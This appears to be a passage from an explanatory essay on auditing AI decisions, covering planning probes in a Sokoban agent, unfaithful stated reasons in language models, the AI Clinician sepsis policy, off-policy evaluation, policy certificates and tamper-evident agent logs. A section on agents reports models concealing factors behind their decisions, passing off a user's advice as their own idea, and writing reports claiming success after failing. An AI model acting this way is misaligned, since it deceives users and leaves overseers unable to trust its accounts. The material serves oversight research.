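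The researchers first guessed what a plan might look like. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, it could record the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each direction is recorded as up, down, left, right or never. The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that try to predict these directions from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the information had to come from the network's own calculations.

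The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network builds several routes at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. It sometimes starts with an obvious route that won't work, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

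A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

new activations = old activations + vector for the desired answer

An attempt counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Control attempts used vectors from untrained probes.

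| Part of the network changed | Agent walks the long way (control) | Agent pushes a box the long way (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers predicted what the network should contain, found it, and changed the agent's behaviour by changing it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also studied the causal role of plans in a network of this type, and found that its planning carries over to larger levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since worked out much of how such a network stores its plan and which components extend it.

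An examiner who could read a plan would know what a system was planning to do before it acted. For the sepsis system, that might mean seeing at noon that the network was already heading towards a much larger dose at eight. But plans are unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the board is a grid, the network's activations have the same layout, and the researchers could guess what a plan would consist of. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

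### The reasons language models give

An agent built on a language model can describe its reasons in ordinary words, often before it acts, but that description may not be accurate.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear among the reasons it gives. They asked seven models from 2025 to decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students.

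1. A language model reads some of the applications and suggests what might influence the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
2. For each suggestion, it writes two versions of every application that differ only in that respect.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The program counts the pairs in which the decision changed. It reports a hidden factor if the changes go mostly in one direction, by more than chance would explain, and the reasons cite the factor in at most 30% of those pairs.

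In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and acceptable in the other. One model approved applicants 4.8 points more often if they seemed proficient in English. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about three to five points without citing gender.

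The method seems reliable. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method caught 85% of the hidden biases, and it never reported a bias that the model had stated openly. A hidden factor isn't necessarily unfair, and the direction of an effect may partly reflect other differences between the two versions. Still, an applicant who read the reasons for her refusal could not have known that a different religion might have changed the result.

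Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by asking something different. If a model's reasons are true, they should help people predict what it will do in similar cases. The researchers gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked other models to predict the answers for patients who differed in one or two respects, with and without the stated reasons. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

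(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is the 6-point gain divided by the 20-point gap to perfect accuracy, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

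However, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The two studies are compatible. An effect of 3.7 percentage points changes few decisions, so someone who knew nothing about it could still predict almost all of them. Stated reasons can therefore show a developer roughly how a model decides without helping a regulator find discrimination. The regulator would do better to test the model with pairs of applications, as with any other opaque model.

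*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that existing tests can settle whether such reasons are faithful. A model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice, but the tests usually assume that a model with a fixed way of reasoning gives a fixed answer. This is a fair objection to judging a single explanation, but it is weaker against results averaged over thousands of cases.

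### Reasons for a series of actions

Those experiments concern single decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that had to navigate a small grid, pick up a key and unlock a door, writing out its reasoning before every move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose immediately, which showed how its preference for a move developed.

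The model gave the action it eventually took an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In a typical decision, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through. Where the model clearly stated a choice in the text, the preference had usually settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who read the reasoning as a record of how the model decided would therefore place the decision much too late.

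The reasoning text did affect the model's choice of action. When the researchers gave the model reasoning taken from a different situation, it mostly chose the action that matched that reasoning, with an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best action always changed the choice when the model's confidence in its eventual action was below 70%, and changed it in 62.5% of cases even when confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the activations worked much less well than in Sokoban. Pushing them towards a target action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

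The model's answers about its surroundings also explained little. The researchers asked it about its situation at different points in the reasoning, and compared the answers before and after 682 changes in its preferred action. Only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming correct or incorrect. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. An explanation based on the information the model had would have missed the fault, which lay in how it used that information. The study tested one fairly small model in one simple grid, and larger systems may be better at using such information to choose actions.

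Other failures matter more directly for accountability because they obscure who did what. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user and found that they often adopted it as their own idea. The agents' use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. Someone reading an agent's account might blame the developer for a mistake that the user suggested.

An agent can also misreport the result. *MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that fail at a task and then write a final report that leads the user to believe they succeeded. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that gave a false account of its own action. A false report can be as fluent as a true one, so a reader can't tell them apart by the wording. *MCAIR* defines the failure by comparing the report with the steps taken during the task, which requires a record of those steps.

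## What must an audit of a sequence of decisions establish?

A sequence of decisions can cause harm even when each decision follows the rules. An auditor who only checks each step against a rule will miss this harm, even with a complete record of the steps. Suppose a hospital forbids its sepsis system to give more than 240 millilitres of fluid an hour, and the system gives a patient 200 an hour for three days. Every dose obeys the rule, but the patient receives 14.4 litres in total, which can collect in the tissues and damage the organs.

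If the family asks the hospital to explain "the decision", it isn't clear which decision that is. The last doses were dangerous only because of the earlier ones. Similarly, when Uber deactivates a driver for low ratings, those ratings have accumulated over many trips. The real mistake may have been leaving the running total of fluid out of the model's state.

Decisions also affect the evidence used to judge them. If doctors stop treating patients they expect to die, and those patients then die, the doctors appear from the records to have been right. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, warn about such self-fulfilling prophecies, but also ask whether some of these doctors had correctly recognised who was dying, which an auditor can't determine from the records alone.

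### Six questions instead of one

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, argues that "auditability" covers six separate questions, though the word suggests a single grade. Liu studied two small simulated tasks, cart-pole and Acrobot (a two-part arm that has to swing itself up). For each task, Liu trained eight neural networks from different random starting points and described each network's behaviour as a list of rules.

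| Question | How Liu tested it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record what ran? | Replayed every recorded step | Why the policy acted as it did |
| Can a compressed copy restore the record? | Decoded it and compared the two | Whether anyone can understand the policy |
| Do the rules cover new cases? | Counted new steps that matched a rule | Whether the policy is any good |
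| Do policies with similar rules act alike? | Compared their actions in fresh states | Whether they share a common core |
| Do rules from several policies work together? | Measured the return and counted conflicts | Whether there was a better way to settle the conflicts |
| Are the estimates of future reward reliable? | Checked them on new data | Whether a policy built on them would do well |

To write the rules, Liu divided each measurement into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 types of state for cart-pole. Liu listed a rule for a type of state if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of its visits.

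Liu compared two lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of 100 rules with 72 in common contain 128 different rules, so their overlap is 72/128, or 0.56. Pairs of cart-pole networks also averaged 0.56. In one pair with an overlap of 0.58, the rules agreed in all 77 types of state that both lists covered. But when Liu compared the two networks in 10,000 fresh states, they chose the same action in only 51.4% of them, which is about what chance would produce because cart-pole has just two actions.

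Liu suggests that the types of state may be too broad, so two networks can share a rule for a type and still differ in most of its states. Another possible reason is that the rules came from training, when the networks were still learning and chose partly at random, whereas the comparison used the finished networks. This mismatch had a large effect on Acrobot, where the worst possible score is −500. A policy that combined all eight lists scored −443 with rules from the training actions and −142 with rules from the actions each network preferred.

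An auditor who relied on rule lists could therefore approve an update to a sepsis policy that changed the doses for half the patients. High coverage can also mislead her. When Liu forced the cart-pole networks to follow their own rules during training, the share of new steps covered by a rule rose from 48% to 76% on average. But in the covered states, the rate at which the networks' own preferences matched the rules fell from 89% to 68%. About 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps where a rule had dictated the action, so training had little chance to expose a wrong rule, and none of the networks ever dropped one.

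The evidence is narrow. The study covered two small control tasks with eight training runs each, and the figure of 51.4% comes from a single pair of networks. On Acrobot, the lists hardly overlapped in the first place (0.10). The study can't show how often networks with similar rules behave differently, but one clear case is enough to show that an auditor has to test behaviour separately.

### Judging a new policy from old records

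Liu could test the networks by running them, but a hospital can't try an unproven policy on patients to see how many survive. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's results from records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment.

A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. The weight of one patient's history is

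*w* = Π π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*), multiplied over all steps

and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of *wG* over all patients, where *G* is the return. If the new policy allows only one action in each state, a single different dose makes the weight zero. A patient then counts only if the doctors did exactly what the policy would have done at every step.

Suppose the doctors chose the new policy's action half the time. The probability that a ten-step history matches the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so 10,000 patients would yield about ten matches. For a three-day history with 18 decisions, the probability is 1 in 262,144, and 10,000 patients would probably yield none.

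Each of the ten matching patients has a weight of 1,024. If nine live (+1) and one dies (−1), the estimate is 1,024 × 8/10,000, or 0.82. If two die instead, it falls to 0.61. Chance could also produce twelve matches with eleven survivors, giving an estimate of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Weighted importance sampling prevents impossible estimates like this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains, this makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. But the estimate still depends on about ten patients.

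Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used real sepsis records and found that, on average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had histories that matched the learned policy. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because short histories match more easily. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

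The method also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave larger doses to patients who looked worse than their measurements, and nobody recorded how they looked, large doses will seem more harmful than they are. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that nothing important is missing, so someone who knows the disease has to make that case.

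### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the best-known policy for treating sepsis, the AI Clinician, in 2018. The policy recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Doctors still debate the right balance between the two, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, so nobody could simply check the recommendations against a list of correct doses.

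1. The researchers took records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided them into four-hour periods.
2. Using 80% of these records, a program sorted the periods into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group became a state. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.
3. The program counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
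4. With a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days, −100 for dying and γ = 0.99, it calculated the policy with the highest expected return.
5. The researchers repeated this for 500 different groupings. They used weighted importance sampling on the other 20% of the records to estimate each policy's value, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit.
6. They tested that policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was death in hospital.

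The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. The conversion is rough (16.4% of the test patients actually died in hospital), but an improvement anywhere near this size would be extraordinary. According to the same paper, new treatments tried over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

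The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give about the recommended doses. The university's announcement was headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

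The policy is a table of 750 rows, each with one pair of doses, so it is simpler in form than a neural network. Anyone could look up a row, but each row stands for a cluster of dozens of measurements, which a doctor might not recognise as a kind of patient.

### Flaws that statistics exposed

Komorowski and colleagues had also estimated the value of never giving either drug. In most of the 500 models, it was higher than the estimated value of the doctors' decisions. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was flawed, since it implies that septic patients do better on average without these treatments.

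Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already found the same effect in a similar experiment. A no-treatment policy matches only patients who never received either drug, and these tend to be the least ill. The comparison is therefore between untreated mild cases and all treated cases.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave the same explanation in a reply to their critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They argued that their own policy couldn't be benefiting from this bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors use. The policy hadn't simply learned to do nothing, but a method that can rank no treatment above intensive care needs independent support before anyone trusts its evaluation of another policy.

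The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That may be enough evidence to judge a single step, but not a whole course of treatment. At 5% a step, doctors' actions would match the recommendations three times in a row in only one of every 8,000 histories. To avoid discarding patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations, the original evaluation treated the policy as if it took the recommended action 99% of the time and the other actions 1% of the time in total. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, all else equal.

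The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a policy of their own. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the curve was much the same for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The sickest patients receive very large doses and die most often. Because most recommended doses are small by comparison, the gap largely measures how ill the patient was.

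In another test, they changed only the random starting point of the program that groups patients into states. With 100 groups, the resulting policies matched the original on 26% of treatments. In such a system, a patient's dose can depend heavily on a random number.

### Flaws that people saw by reading

Comparing the recommended doses with the patient's condition revealed other problems. Jeter and colleagues plotted one patient's course and saw that the policy suggested no treatment during a 15-hour stretch, although blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of it. However, the doses came from their own re-creation of the AI Clinician. They trained this version on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and used one-hour periods. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, one patient under a different model shows little about the original.

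The example is more worrying because Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that showed the same tendency, recommending minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many still die. The records contain almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely try, might work better. In another experiment, the policy could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it did so far more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

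Readers could also find faults in the design. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can fall, be treated and recover within four hours. Jeter and colleagues point out that the summary of that period may show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, so the policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" but said that shorter periods would often lack data. The question was still open in 2025, when *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* examined it.

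A single case proves little, but the same kind of reading can be repeated across many patients to count how often a problem occurs. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four dangerous decisions and searched the Boston records for them. The team again included some of the developers.

| Dangerous decision | Times a patient was at risk | How often doctors made it |
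|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.9% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made three of these decisions less often than the doctors did, and its rate for the third one in the table did not differ significantly from theirs. In total it made 20,079 dangerous recommendations, about 7% fewer than the doctors' 21,489. The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, which lowered the number to 18,929.

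Checking recommended doses against written rules provides better evidence than the survival estimates because an auditor doesn't have to guess what would have happened to the patients. The fluid rule also takes the course of treatment into account, since one of its conditions is that the patient has retained more than 10 litres. But the rules cover only dangers that someone thought of, and avoiding those dangers doesn't show that more patients would live.

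Festor and colleagues also estimated the policies' values at 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the safer version and 0 for the doctors. On the original scale, this would mean that almost nobody died under the AI Clinician and half of all patients died under the doctors. In the original Boston data, about 19% of patients died within 90 days, so the estimates clearly can't be taken literally, whether or not the ranking is correct.

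### What the explanations contributed

The 2018 paper called the AI Clinician's decisions "clinically interpretable". To support this, the researchers trained random forests to predict when doctors gave each drug and when the AI Clinician recommended it, then ranked the patient measurements by how much they improved the predictions. The AI Clinician seemed to rely mainly on sensible measurements.

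Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking does not explain why the policy recommended a dose for a particular patient. Komorowski and colleagues agreed, but defended it as a way to compare the policy with doctors in general. It is a weak check even for that purpose, because a policy that withheld drugs from the sickest patients would also depend on blood pressure and severity, so its ranking could look just as sensible. This explanation revealed none of the flaws described above.

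Explanations were more useful when Festor and colleagues applied SHAP to the doctors' dangerous decisions. Doctors more often left very low blood pressure untreated in patients with low severity scores, which suggests they may have accepted it in people who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of these decisions weren't mistakes, and the AI Clinician deserves less credit for avoiding them. The explanation didn't prove this, but it gave the researchers a reason to examine the decisions as well as count them.

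### Still no test on patients

After the 2018 paper, the team planned to try the system in British hospitals and commercialise it, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. A few months later, the developers wrote in their reply to Jeter and colleagues that it was "nowhere near ready" to be used as a medical device.

Later experiments mainly studied how doctors respond to the AI Clinician. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined six simulated patients and received safe or unsafe advice. Such experiments can show whether doctors follow bad recommendations, but not whether patients live longer. No published trial seems to have measured survival under the AI Clinician's doses. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a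 review from September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

Better statistics may not solve one problem with the records themselves. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose treatment doctors seemed to have withdrawn, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. The rule excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within a day. This is reasonable, but it may also exclude patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early. Patients who survived after stopping it remain in the data, so stopping could look safer than it is.

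In their 2026 article, Komorowski and colleagues question the assumption that sepsis is always reversible. They say it may be part of dying for some frail patients, and that current models can't distinguish these patients from those who could recover. A policy rewarded only for survival would treat both groups as if the right dose could save them.

### A guarantee before each patient

Off-policy evaluation judges a fixed policy from old data. A system that keeps learning raises another problem, since its performance can drop sharply while it tries something new. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that such a system should state how well it expects to do before each episode, such as the treatment of one patient. A certificate has two parts:

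- a range that contains the current policy's expected return, and
- a limit on how far that return falls below the best possible one.

The algorithm uses the same model of its environment to calculate an upper limit on what the best policy could achieve and a lower limit on what its current policy will achieve. If the return is 1 when the patient lives and 0 otherwise, limits of 0.85 and 0.70 mean that the expected survival rate is between 70% and 85%, and at most 15 percentage points below the best possible rate. A hospital that requires at least 75% would have a doctor take over. For an unusual patient the range would be wider, because the system has less relevant experience.

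An algorithm could always be right by announcing a range from 0% to 100%. Dann and colleagues therefore require the certificates to become tighter as well as being correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate must hold, and there must be a limit on how many can be wider than any given ε. For *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, their algorithm's limit grows in proportion to

*SAH*²/ε² + *S*²*AH*³/ε

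apart from logarithmic factors. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions, 18 steps, and ε set to a tenth of the largest possible return, this comes to about 46 billion patients. It is a worst-case figure, and certificates may become useful much sooner, but it suggests that the guarantee suits problems far smaller than sepsis. The algorithm also learns by trying uncertain actions, which would be hard to justify with critically ill people.

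A certificate covers a policy's average result, so it can be correct even if a patient dies under that policy. Dann and colleagues suggest that high-stakes uses may need certificates about bad outcomes as well as averages. Still, a hospital that issues a certificate commits to a figure before anyone knows the result, and a regulator could later compare hundreds of these figures with what happened.

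For a single dose, the system of Sun and colleagues similarly measures how far the present case lies from any combination of the stored cases it relies on. They prove that the resulting error in the predicted outcome is at most proportional to that distance, so a doctor can take a large distance as a warning that the past cases are a poor guide.

### What an agent's log must contain

Agents built on language models are harder to audit than a table of doses because they can take in almost any text and act on outside systems. Liu didn't study such agents, but the record-keeping in that study indicates what their logs would need. To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs at least:

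- everything the model received before it acted, including instructions, messages, documents and results from other software, with the source of each;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and any random numbers that affected its output;
- each action, the permission it relied on and the response from the outside system; and
- every point at which a person approved, changed or overrode something.

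The log should include source labels because agents can present a user's bad advice as their own idea, and it should include the responses because an auditor often can't obtain them again. Liu's checking program reran more than a million cart-pole steps in a simulator and got exactly the recorded results, but nobody can rerun a payment or a patient's reaction to a drug. The log should also keep the agent's stated reasons, which show what it wrote but don't prove why it acted.

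An auditor must also be able to detect later changes. Liu links the records with hashes, short strings that a program calculates from data. The hash of record *t* depends on that record and the hash before it:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, record *t*)

Liu altered one reward in a copy of a log, deliberately without recalculating the hashes, and the checking program rejected the copy at that step. But a company that controls its whole log could change a record and recalculate everything after it, so it would have to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals, much like the commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed. Even then, an auditor couldn't tell from the hashes whether the entries were true when the company made them.

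With a full record, an auditor can return to one step, remove the user's advice from the input and see whether the agent still acts the same way. If it acts differently, the advice affected that step. To find out whether the advice caused the final harm, the auditor would have to let the agent continue from there and simulate every system and person that would have responded.
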